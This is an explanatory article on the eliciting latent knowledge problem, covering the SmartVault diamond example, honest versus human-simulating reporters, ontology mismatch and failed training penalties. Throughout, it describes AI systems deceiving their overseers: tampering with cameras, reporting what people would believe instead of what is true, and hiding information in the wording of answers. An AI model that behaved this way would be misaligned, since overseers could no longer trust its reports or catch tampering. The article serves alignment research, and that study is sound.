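# Honest reporting and the transparency of latent knowledge in the eliciting latent knowledge problem

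## The vault, the predictor and the two reporters

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world when its trainers cannot check the answer. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. Their report presents a thought experiment and a series of possible training methods, and argues that each method could fail. ARC then offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, counts 197 proposals and 32 prizes totalling $274,000.

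### The SmartVault

In the thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault holds a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators, which are devices that move or switch things. The owner can watch the room through the camera, but she does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them for her.

The core of the AI is a predictor. It uses what the camera has shown so far and a candidate plan (a sequence of actuator movements) to forecast what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People judge forecast videos, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many candidate plans and picks one whose forecast looks good.

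People can follow a simple plan step by step, but for a complicated plan they must rely mostly on the video, and some complicated plans protect only the picture of the diamond. The AI might replace the stone with a fake or tamper with the camera. In Alexander's version, a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the front of the lens and leaves with the real one. The owner sees a diamond and approves. Alexander stresses that the thief has not outwitted the AI. Even an AI that could easily stop him would let this happen, because training rewarded whatever looked good on camera.

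More cameras would help, as would a guard who walks in and looks. Christiano and colleagues support using independent sensors but do not want to depend on them. Sensors that catch a crude plan may still miss a sophisticated one. A guard's written report is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself. They also dislike a setup in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

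### What the predictor has to "know"

Their alternative starts from a fact about the predictor. Suppose a plan leaves a photo over the lens and the pedestal empty, and the predictor correctly forecasts a video of a diamond sitting still. It could hardly have done so by treating the camera as unobstructed, since an unobstructed camera would have shown the empty pedestal. So the predictor's internal computation must somehow reflect the tampering, and the forecast must depend on it.

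Latent knowledge is information like this, which a system holds and uses internally but its questioners cannot observe. Christiano gives a more ordinary example in the abstract of a talk that Gerlach listed as *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model that predicts the next frame of a video may infer the positions and velocities of the objects in it, though its only task is to produce the frame.

ARC has no formal definition of "knowledge" and often puts the verb "know" in quotation marks. Its report uses cases where there is little doubt about what the system knows. One informal sign ARC looks for is a feature of the computation that reliably correlates with some fact in the world, where this correlation is part of the reason the system performs well. Whether such a feature is a belief is a separate question.

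"Latent" also needs a reference point, because a fact hidden from one party may be plain to another. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the term relative to whoever is asking the questions. Their example is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. The planet was then observable for Galle but still latent for anyone without such an instrument. An AI system can have the same advantage over its questioners if it has more sensors than they do. It can also have an advantage when both have the same data. In another of their examples, a drone sends its operator the raw output of its laser rangefinder. The operator can make nothing of the cloud of points, but the drone's software can use it to estimate the size and distance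 of each object.

### The reporter

The predictor outputs video and cannot answer questions, even if it holds the information the owner wants. ARC therefore imagines adding a second output, or "head", called the reporter, which answers questions in human language. The network first computes what is going on in the vault. One head then turns the result into a video, and the reporter uses the same result to answer questions.

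ARC deliberately uses ordinary questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" It limits itself to what it calls narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew the facts. A case where a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off falls within this limit. ARC sets aside the borderline case of a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years. The questions are all about the vault and its contents, not about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

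### Bayes nets

To say precisely what a good reporter would do, ARC needs a picture of what goes on inside the predictor, and for this it uses a Bayes net. Drawn on paper, a Bayes net is a set of circles joined by arrows. Each circle, or node, stands for something that could turn out one way or another, such as whether the diamond is in the room. An arrow from one node to a second means that the second depends on the first, and no path along the arrows ever leads back to its starting point. Each node carries a rule giving the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it (its "parents"). Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

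Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Pr(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × Pr(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

To reason with the net, one fixes the nodes one has observed and works out the probabilities of the rest.

The vault can be modelled as a net with three nodes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the diamond is gone and, independently, a 1 per cent chance that a photo of it covers the lens. Both nodes point to a third, the image on the screen, which shows a diamond if the real one is there or the photo is. When the screen shows a diamond, the real one can be gone only if the photo is up. The probability of both is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the probability that the screen shows a diamond is 1 − 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.901. An observer who sees only the screen should therefore put the chance of theft at 0.001 / 0.901, or about 0.1 per cent. A second observer sees the same screen but knows that the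 plan put a photo over the lens. The image gives her no evidence about the diamond, so her estimate stays at 10 per cent, about ninety times higher. If she also knows that the plan let a thief in, her estimate should be higher still.

The example shows a gap in the argument that the predictor "knows" what happened. With the photo in place, the image is the same whether or not the diamond is there, so an accurate forecast requires the predictor to keep track of the photo but not necessarily the diamond. That may be enough for ARC's purpose, because the owner could ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room and reject any plan for which the answer is no, without learning how the tampering worked.

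ARC supposes that the predictor reasons with one Bayes net and people with another, and the two need not have the same nodes. Where a person's net has a single node for the diamond's location, the predictor's might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. Christiano and colleagues say they don't expect a real neural network to be this tidy. They use the Bayes net as a test case because it is one way a predictor might work, and they want a training method that succeeds however the predictor works.

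### Two ways to answer

Given this picture, ARC describes two reporters that training might produce.

The direct translator, which ARC also calls the honest reporter, converts the predictor's internal state into the concepts people use and answers from the result. If the predictor's net represents a photo over the lens, the translated version does too.

The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the forecast video alone, and gives that conclusion as its answer. It has access to the predictor's information about the photo but doesn't use it.

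In ARC's phrasing, the direct translator reports what the human *should* believe, and the human simulator reports what the human *would* believe. These are usually the same. If the diamond sits safely in view of a working camera, both reporters answer that it is there, and if a thief carries it off in plain sight, both answer that it is gone. They differ only when a person could not tell from the plan and the video what happened in the vault. If the photo covers the lens and the pedestal is empty, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. An owner who relied on the human simulator would still approve plans that fool her. Training does not easily separate the two reporters, because they agree on every question the trainers can answer themselves.

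After the contest ended, the contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator remained in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models for stricter oversight than they currently face, uses it to introduce ELK.

### Honest, or readable?

The direct translator is called "honest", a term related to truthfulness, candour and legibility. Honesty means saying what one believes to be true. Truthfulness means saying what is in fact true. Candour is willingness to answer fully. Legibility, the sense of "transparency" that matters here, means that an outsider can learn what a system knows, whether or not the system cooperates.

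A football referee can illustrate all four. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, he has to rule on an offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. This time they are wrong, and he passes on their call in good faith. He is honest, but what he says is false. A bribed referee who calls offside against his own belief is dishonest, even if the call happens to be right. If journalists ask the first referee how confident he was and he walks past them, he has not lied, but he has not been candid. And if he mutters his doubts into a microphone he is wearing, anyone with the recording can learn what he thought, whatever he later tells the press. This is legibility, and the recording would reveal the bribed referee's thoughts just as well.

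Published usage is less orderly. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a passage on honesty written for Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. The passage uses "truthful" to mean sincerely asserting only what one believes, which is honesty in the sense above. "Forthright" means volunteering information the user would want, which is close to candour. "Transparent" means having no hidden agenda and not lying about oneself, but the passage explicitly allows Claude to decline to share information about itself, so a model could fully meet that standard and still be illegible.

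Honesty and legibility are hard to separate in practice because testing a model's honesty requires some legibility. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" to be false, and adds that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

ARC has described ELK both as a problem of honesty and as a problem of translation. For the prize contest, it described the goal as getting models to "honestly answer" straightforward questions to which they know the right answer. When it announced the report, it named the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the report, Christiano and colleagues also consider doing without questions. Researchers who understood the network well enough might find a neuron that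 tracks whether the diamond is in the room, and look at it. They regard this approach and the trained reporter as very closely related. Yet it would be odd to call the neuron honest, much as it would be odd to call an accurate thermometer honest.

A reporter that translates faithfully could be described as honest or as making the predictor readable, and the choice affects what counts as success. An honest speaker says what it believes, so calling the reporter honest requires showing that it makes claims and that there is a belief behind them. A readable instrument only has to be accurate about what it measures, which here is the predictor.

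## How the honest reporter translates the predictor's world model

The predictor works out what happened in the vault in order to forecast the video. The direct translator only puts the result into terms that people use.

### From coordinates to an answer

The predictor uses the first part of the video and the candidate plan to compute a joint distribution over its other nodes. This distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values those nodes could have, and the predictor uses it to forecast the rest of the video.

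The translator then fills in the human's Bayes net. For each human node, it has a function that computes the node's value from some of the predictor's nodes. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the location of the diamond. The human might have a single node for it, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country", while the predictor has a node for each position (x, y, z). The function searches the positions for the diamond and sets the human node to the value that fits its coordinates.

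The predictor is rarely certain where the diamond will end up. The translator therefore has to apply the function to every state of affairs that the predictor considers possible, and add up the probabilities:

Pr(human node = v) = sum of Pr(s′) over all predictor states s′ that the function maps to v

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.03 to states with the diamond somewhere in the vault, 0.90 to states with it in the thief's bag a few streets away, and 0.07 to states with it abroad. The human node's three options then get these same probabilities. The translator answers each question from whichever human nodes a person would have used. If the owner asks whether the diamond is still in the vault, the translator answers "almost certainly not".

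The predictor may represent the diamond's position to the millimetre, but the human node records only which broad option holds, so the translation loses some detail. The function can also be hard to write, because translating one human concept can require translating several others. The diamond's coordinates are enough to determine whether it is in the vault, but not whether it is in a robber's pack, because packs move. The function must also locate the pack, and the predictor may have no node for packs or robbers, only nodes for what fills each point in space.

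Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot specify these functions in general, or even give a precise reason to expect that they exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's net both forecast well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so a correct translation would go from the predictor's net to reality, and from reality to the human's net. This gives no method for finding the translation, because in the cases that matter the trainers cannot see the reality that connects the two nets.

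### What the human simulator carries over

The human simulator takes only the plan and the video, including the part the predictor forecasts, and fills in the rest of the human's net as a person would. Then it reads off the answer as the direct translator does.

A numerical example from Christiano and colleagues shows that the simulator still benefits from the predictor's skill at forecasting. Some plans have an innocuous-looking feature, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location, that is a step towards corrupting the camera. For these plans, the predictor gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the vault stops the thief, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People notice the memory access but see no significance in it, and they give tampering and a successful defence a 1 per cent chance each. If the diamond did look safe, they would consider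 the two explanations equally likely.

The simulator splits the predictor's 50 per cent evenly, as the human would, and reports a 25 per cent chance of tampering and a 25 per cent chance that the vault protected the diamond. The direct translator reports 49 per cent and 1 per cent. The simulator forecasts what the camera will show as well as the predictor does, but it explains the forecast only as well as a person would.

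### Both reporters in symbols

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had written the two reporters in a compact notation. The human's model of the world is

W = (S, P, Ω, O)

Here S is the set of trajectories, which are possible sequences of events. P is a probability distribution over trajectories, covering both how things start and how they develop. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O maps each trajectory to the observation it would produce. The AI has its own model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Its trajectories may be made up of quite different things from the human's, but Ω is the same because both models are about the same videos. The plan has no symbol of its own and can count as part of the observation.

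A further function, Answer(q, p), takes a question q and a distribution p over the human's trajectories, and gives the answer in ordinary language. An idealised person who has observed ω answers like this:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

She keeps only the trajectories that would have produced ω, weighs them by her own probabilities, and answers from the result. This is the human simulator. The direct translator needs one more ingredient, a map c from the AI's trajectories to the human's:

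IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

It does the inference in the AI's model, with the AI's probabilities, and only then translates.

The simulator can also serve as a kind of translation, though an indirect one. From an AI trajectory s′, compute what the camera would show, and then ask which human trajectories would have shown the same thing:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Both c and c* translate the AI's description of the world into human terms, but c* first converts it into what the camera shows. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a blog post written after a week's work with Christiano, gives the example of an AI with a detailed simulation of a room where someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The simulated room contains no cat, so c gives a room without one. But c* gives a room with a cat, because a person would infer from the video that one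 is there.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let T mean that the plan tampers with the camera, and D that the diamond is present afterwards. If the plan tampers with the camera, the diamond is probably gone, so P(D | T) = 0.02. If it doesn't, P(D | no T) = 0.99. A tampered camera always shows a diamond, and an untampered one shows a diamond only if it is there.

All of this is the same for the predictor and the human. They differ only on the plan, which is too complicated for a person to read. The predictor assigns tampering a probability of 0.98, and the human assigns it 0.001. Multiplying the probabilities gives each a joint distribution over four states.

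| State of the vault | Screen shows | Predictor's probability | Human's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering, diamond present | Diamond | 0.0196 | 0.00002 |
| Tampering, diamond gone | Diamond | 0.9604 | 0.00098 |
| No tampering, diamond present | Diamond | 0.0198 | 0.98901 |
| No tampering, diamond gone | Empty pedestal | 0.0002 | 0.00999 |

Now suppose the video shows the diamond. This rules out the bottom row. To get the probability that the diamond is really there, each reporter adds up the remaining rows in which it is present and divides by the total of all the remaining rows. The direct translator uses the predictor's column:

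P(D | diamond on screen) = (0.0196 + 0.0198) / 0.9998 ≈ 0.04

The human simulator uses the human's column:

P(D | diamond on screen) = (0.00002 + 0.98901) / 0.99001 ≈ 0.999

The translator answers that the diamond has almost certainly gone, and the simulator answers that it is almost certainly safe.

The two reporters agree when the person can read the plan. If the plan locks the doors and plainly leaves the camera alone, the person and the predictor both put the probability of tampering at 0.001, and both reporters give a probability of 0.999 that the diamond is there. If the plan openly hangs a photo in front of the lens, the person and the predictor both put tampering at 0.98, and both reporters give 0.04, even though the video shows a diamond. The human simulator gives this low answer because it reports what a person would believe after seeing both the video and the plan, and a person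 who knew about the photo would not trust the video.

In this example, the map c doesn't need to translate anything, because the human and the predictor use the same two variables. The difference between them comes entirely from what they know about the plan. Translation becomes a separate problem only when the variables differ.

### Different variables: the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life as a case with different variables that they could specify completely. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

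In this version, the predictor models the world as it really is, cell by cell. The people in this world can see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They think in terms of objects, each with a typical size and behaviour. For example, one type has a count of five and moves diagonally, while another has a count of four and stays still. They use the catch-all labels "active" and "stable" for anything they can't make out. They don't know that each familiar object is a precise pattern of cells.

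Suppose someone asks how likely a given object is to be in a given place at a given time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells for that object and adds up the predictor's probabilities for all the histories of the grid in which the pattern is in that place at that time. For each possible history, the human simulator computes the counts that people would see and the probability they would give, based on those counts, that the object is there at that time. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each by the predictor's probability for that history.

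*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a similar set-up that includes a deception. People in it distinguish "still life", which does not change, from "soup", which changes unpredictably, and they rely on thick walls of still life to protect something valuable. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell counts, so that it looks like still life from outside. The direct translator answers that this part of the wall is now soup, while the human simulator answers that it is still life.

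The translator in these examples needs little more than a dictionary that gives the cell pattern for each object. The examples show that a system can answer truthfully in human terms even when its own model contains only cells. It is less clear how far this generalizes, because the Game of Life example guarantees that every human object corresponds to an exact cell pattern, and nobody has given a similar guarantee for diamonds, let alone people.

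### What counts as success

ARC's formal statement of the problem begins with an AI system that has no reporter. A solution must produce a version of that system that can also answer questions. This version must need only a similar amount of computation to train, run at a similar speed, and do its original job about as well when nobody asks it anything. The main condition is that it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues rely on informal criteria for what the system "knows".

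The condition requires more than not lying. A reporter that answered every awkward question with "I can't tell" would fail if the predictor's state clearly pointed to a better answer. In the worked example, "It has probably gone" is a better answer than "I can't tell", so the reporter has to give it. To that extent the condition requires candour, at least on questions someone has thought to ask.

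Direct translation also requires the reporter to use the right words, which honesty in the ordinary sense does not. The Italian word *caldo* means "hot", but an English visitor might easily think it means "cold". If she tells a waiter that her cold soup is *caldo*, she isn't lying, because she has said what she believes in the words she thinks express it, but she has still misinformed him. A reporter that made this kind of mistake would fail ARC's condition, provided that the system as a whole understood the question. Christiano and colleagues count the system as understanding a question if it can predict how people would use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases.

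The condition requires the direct translator to report what is in the predictor's world model, even where that model is wrong. Christiano and colleagues discuss the possibility that a human operator might think of a trick that fools even the AI. The direct translator would then pass on the predictor's mistake, but it would still meet the condition because the system "knew" of no better answer.

Much of the predictor can stay opaque, including how the plan tampered with the camera and what the AI is trying to do. The predictor may also model events that people have no concepts for and so cannot ask about. Even a perfectly successful reporter would make the predictor legible only on the questions people can ask.

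### When the concepts do not match

"Ontology identification" is ARC's name for the task of finding the right map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An ontology here is the set of concepts a person or an AI uses to model the world. The task is hard when the AI's concepts differ from those of the people who question it, a difference called an ontology mismatch.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that people might think of the world in terms of solid objects while the AI thinks in terms of atoms. They find this picture usebut don't consider such a deep physical mismatch very likely. The AI might also use higher-level concepts than people do. For example, it might forecast events decades ahead from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's model of the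 world is not recognisably higher-level or lower-level than the human one and may have no short explanation. They point to existing large language models, whose internal computations researchers can only partly recognise.

When an AI's concepts don match a person's, it is unclear what counts as a faithful translation. ARC's most helpful example is an AI that represents the world as physical fields, with nothing staying the same from one moment to the next. The person questioning it thinks of solid objects that last. At 7.06 pm he asks whether this is the same chair he was sitting on a minute ago. If the AI used its own concepts, it might answer that there are no lasting chairs. Christiano and colleagues want it to answer yes, because in the person's model, being the same chair explains why the chair at 7.06 looks just like the one at 7.05, and in an ordinary case that explanation is sound.

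Now suppose that at 7.05 somebody replaced the chair with an identical one. The chair now looks the same for a different reason, that someone chose a matching replacement, so it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair has been there all along. The same holds if somebody replaced the chair bit by bit over the minute. People may disagree about whether the result is the same chair, but "nothing has happened to it" is false on any view. It matters much less whether the word "same" strictly applies than whether the translation preserves the person's explanation of what he sees or reveals that the explanation is wrong.

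This standard gives a less comfortable result when the human concept is mistaken. Suppose the AI models flu as the work of viruses, while people blame miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation people have for such a cluster. Christiano and colleagues would intuitively want the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real produces these clusters and "miasma" is the only word these people have for it. If a poisoner had made the guests ill instead, the right answer would be that there was no miasma, even though people would see the same cluster and draw the same conclusion. The standard still separates the two cases, but in the first it has the AI affirm something that its own model does not contain.

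It is hard to call that answer honest in the ordinary sense. A doctor who believed in viruses and told a patient that miasma had made her ill would be saying something he thought false, even if he meant it kindly. People who believe in miasma also believe that it is a foul vapour, and they would take the answer as confirming that, even if one could argue that the answer is true because they use "miasma" for whatever causes such clusters. ARC's argument does not depend on this case. Christiano and colleagues write that they would never accept a question about miasma as a convincing counterexample to a training method, because the human concept is too poor to support unambiguous statements, and they class the difficulty as philosophical.

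A correct translation can also sound absurd. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes people who know nothing of nanotechnology and an AI that predicts tiny machines will build a sandcastle. In terms those people understand, the prediction is that a sandcastle will appear in the bedroom out of nowhere. Their own model gives this almost no probability, so they have good reason to think the translation is wrong.

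That makes it difficult to recognise a correct translation by checking it against human expectations. A natural check would be to translate the AI's picture of the present, let the human model predict what comes next, and see whether the result matches a translation of the AI's own prediction. The blog post points out that a useless map can pass this check. If c sends every state of the world to an empty grid, both results are always an empty grid. A correct map can also fail the check, as in the sandcastle example, because the human model would never have predicted a sandcastle.

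Christiano and colleagues still hope that people would recognize the right map if they saw it. They compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe giving us the code, the computing power to run it, and a program that turns the result into video. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might work out fairly quickly which parts correspond to tables and people, and the answer might then seem obvious. They do not treat this as a solution, because they want but do not have a description of how people would recognize a correct map for any given model.

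### Why the questions are narrow

Narrow elicitation avoids most of these difficulties because it excludes questions with no unambiguous answer. For example, it includes "Did somebody swap the chair?" but not "Was there miasma?"

The restriction exists partly because ARC rejects a training method when somebody can describe a case in which it clearly gives the wrong answer. Every method that Christiano and colleagues examine fails on questions as plain as whether the diamond is in the room, so they don't need to argue about borderline ones. They would regard a method that failed only in debatable cases as major progress.

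They also think that narrow answers may be enough for safety. Suppose a powerful AI predicts a future in which people appear on camera living normal, healthy lives. Its overseers most need to know why the people look that way. The people may really be well, but the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the figures might be machines built to resemble people, or actors trained to seem happy. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the others, but it needn't describe what has happened if the ordinary explanation is false. On this view, people can leave the hard questions about what they ultimately want to their future selves, as long as the AI keeps them safe in the meantime. If it ever becomes debatable whether they are alive and well, something has already gone wrong.

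Asking about causes can sometimes turn a vague question into a clear one. Suppose an AI makes a strawberry from scratch. The question of whether the result is "really" a strawberry may have no definite answer, since nobody has decided exactly which arrangements of atoms count. But we can also ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, and whether that plant grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and these questions do have definite answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest following the chain back to a plant that existed before the AI had done anything unusual.

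An example about chance shows how little a narrow answer may reveal. Alice asks Bob to pick a random number from one to ten, and he picks seven. Unknown to either of them, tiny machines in Bob's brain influenced a neuron so that he would pick it. If someone asks the reporter why Bob chose seven, "randomness" is an acceptable answer, because the person asking has no concept of the machines and treats everything of that kind as noise. But suppose Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine in Bob's brain computes the answer and makes him say "Paris". The person asking now assumes that Bob learned the answer in school, and the reporter would be clearly wrong to confirm that.

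A human informant who knew about the machines and attributed Bob's seven to chance would be deceiving his listener. The reporter can give the same answer and still meet ARC's condition, because "chance" in the listener's model stands for whatever she doesn't model. ARC's condition is more lenient than ordinary honesty here, although it is stricter about vocabulary.

This leniency means that a narrow reporter can miss manipulation. Christiano and colleagues describe a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. Nothing along the way would have looked wrong to him, so a narrow reporter would not flag anything. Christiano and colleagues propose handling such cases separately, by comparing possible futures. The viewer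 could have seen many different advertisements, and beforehand he would have had no strong preference among them. In almost all of the resulting futures, he thinks a world devoted to paperclips would be bad. An AI that compared these futures could identify the paperclip one as an outlier without explaining how the advertisement worked. The AI would have to answer questions about what would have happened if other people had acted differently, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether it could.

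## Why feedback on answers does not single out the honest reporter

Knowing what the direct translator should do is not enough to train one. Developers train a reporter by asking it questions, comparing its answers with human labels, and adjusting the network to lower its loss, which measures the mismatch between them. This training can favour the direct translator only if it gets a lower loss than the human simulator.

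### Equal loss

Christiano and colleagues begin with the method most people would try first. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow every plan from the video and the list of actuator movements. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in obvious ways. People label these cases, the reporter trains on the labels, and the developers hope that it will also answer correctly about plans nobody can follow. Its loss is a sum:

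Loss(reporter) = sum over training questions of penalty(reporter's answer, person's label)

The labels are what a person concluded, so the human simulator matches them. When the person and the predictor are both right, the direct translator gives the same answer. Both reporters then have the same loss on every example. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce that loss, so the labels do not steer it towards either reporter.

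Labelling mistakes can break the tie in favour of the simulator. Suppose that five of 10,000 training questions involve a trick that always fools the labellers. The simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, while the translator answers the five trick questions truthfully and is penalised for each. Random slips do not have this effect, because neither reporter can predict them.

Training can tolerate more labelling errors if it strongly favours the translator for other reasons. Christiano and colleagues reckon that if a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 could be low enough, while a billion examples might require fewer than one error in a billion. To reach such rates, they suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, using a second AI to point out how the person might be wrong, and rechecking the few examples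 that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. They consider labelling errors easier to solve than the tie, which remains even if every label is correct.

Another remedy is to get correct labels for harder cases. In one of ARC's proposals, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result herself. She might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, while a watcher checks for three others and finds nothing. A reporter that simulates the watcher gives the wrong answer, and training on the operator's label penalises it. But a reporter can avoid the penalty by simulating a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on a property of transistors that no person understands.

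Giving the labellers AI assistants raises the standard again, but a reporter can simulate the assisted labellers too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses contest entries that would train the reporter on increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead extrapolate to a judge somewhat better than the last one, whom a clever enough plan could still fool.

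### Penalising the simulator

If the losses are equal, some other property of the reporters has to decide between them. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second term, called a regulariser, to what training minimises:

Total = loss + λ × penalty

λ sets the weight of the penalty. When the honest reporter and the simulator have equal losses, training favours the one with the lower penalty, so the task is to find a penalty that is always higher for the simulator.

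Penalizing complexity looks like a promising way to favor the translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, including how its concepts relate, while the translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. If developers train a separate reporter for each kind of question, each reporter may need only a few definitions.

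The counterexample is a predictor with a very large model. The simulator's complexity depends only on the person's model, while the translator's also depends on the predictor's. In ARC's Game of Life example, the translator's dictionary has to give the exact cell pattern of every object people recognise, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells in those patterns. People's rules grow more slowly, because they describe a "spaceship", a pattern that travels across the grid, only by its direction and speed, whether it has a dozen cells or a million. Once the patterns are large enough, the simulator can be the simpler reporter, and the penalty selects it.

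A more physical version puts successive layers between the human model and the predictor's, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that this is not particularly realistic and that the layers cannot continue forever, but a possible case is enough for their worst-case purposes. They also think translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

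Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. If it works through events one after another, the finished video comes last. For example, a thief might take the diamond and leave a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen might rip some time later. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator can answer only after the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip, because a person's answer depends on it. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalizing the reporter for all the computation that goes into the variables it uses. They would also penalize the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could start from the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

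This penalty fails when the predictor can establish what a person will believe before it establishes what is true. For example, a robber might first tamper with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, then carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. When he tampers with the camera, the predictor has not yet computed whether he will take the diamond, but it can already establish that the owner will think the diamond is safe. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without producing an answer that the labels contradict, the penalty favours it. In the robber's case, the reporter would then answer that the diamond is safe.

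Each of these counterexamples defeats one kind of penalty, but another might still work. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation time, because the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that a clever set of training questions would make this advantage decisive. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 per cent.

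### Rewarding answers that vary

Some contestants started from a different weakness of the simulator. It gives the same answer whenever the plan and the video look the same to a person. The translator's answers can differ between two such cases, because the diamond may be safe in one and stolen in the other. So developers might reward a reporter for answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

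ARC's counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers without regard to what happened. It works out how likely a person would think each possible explanation of the video is, then picks one at random with those probabilities. To make the pick, it can use the predictor's internal state as a seed, an arbitrary starting value that determines all the random numbers a program generates.

Suppose a person who sees the diamond would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely. The reporter might look at the last digit of a number inside the predictor unrelated to the diamond, and report tampering if it is odd and a successful defence if it is even. Its answers would be highly variable and sensitive to the predictor's state, but would contain no information about the vault. Its loss can stay low because, on questions where the labellers are confident, one answer has almost all the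 probability and the reporter nearly always picks it. Where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, so is this randomised version.

Random answers would be of little use, so other contestants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs). The reporter could then hide the information in its wording. If developers strip out the wording, it could encode the information in its choice of answers to questions that people cannot settle. In ARC's simple example, the reporter invents a story about what is happening on the dark side of the Moon and uses it as a code. ARC gave prizes to proposals that blocked the simpler forms of this encoding. Defeating those proposals required the further assumption that the reporter could find such a code without too much computation,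 and ARC does not claim that this is always possible.

Another group of entries would train reporters for a series of gradually more powerful predictors. For a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter might need only a small adjustment. ARC connects this to an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because preserving honesty is easier than abandoning it. The approach may fail when the predictor acquires a second, quite different way of forecasting, for instance in terms of moving objects as well as individual cells. The reporter then needs a new translation for that part of the predictor, and adding a human simulator may be easier. Training could end with a reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a person for the rest.

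### Honest answers and true answers

While ARC looks for cases that break particular training strategies, Friedl and colleagues define the problem formally and prove a result about a class of strategies. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two added kinds of node. A decision node D holds the agent's answer, and a utility node U holds the reward the agent is trained to maximise. The diagram M* describes the world as it is, and Mᴬ describes it as the agent believes it to be.

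A question asks for the value of some variable Y. The answer y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it observes:

Pr in Mᴬ (Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr in Mᴬ (Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible value ŷ

An honest answer is therefore a best guess. If a weather-reporting agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, rain 0.35 and fog 0.25, its honest answer is "sunshine", even though it considers sunshine less likely than not. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because language models usually assert facts rather than report probabilities.

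An agent can always give an honest answer, but it may be unable to give a truthful one because it lacks information, like the football referee whose linesmen were wrong, or because it has a bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues imagine another referee whose linesmen are always right, but who wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them. He ignores their report and makes an honest but false call, disallowing a good goal.

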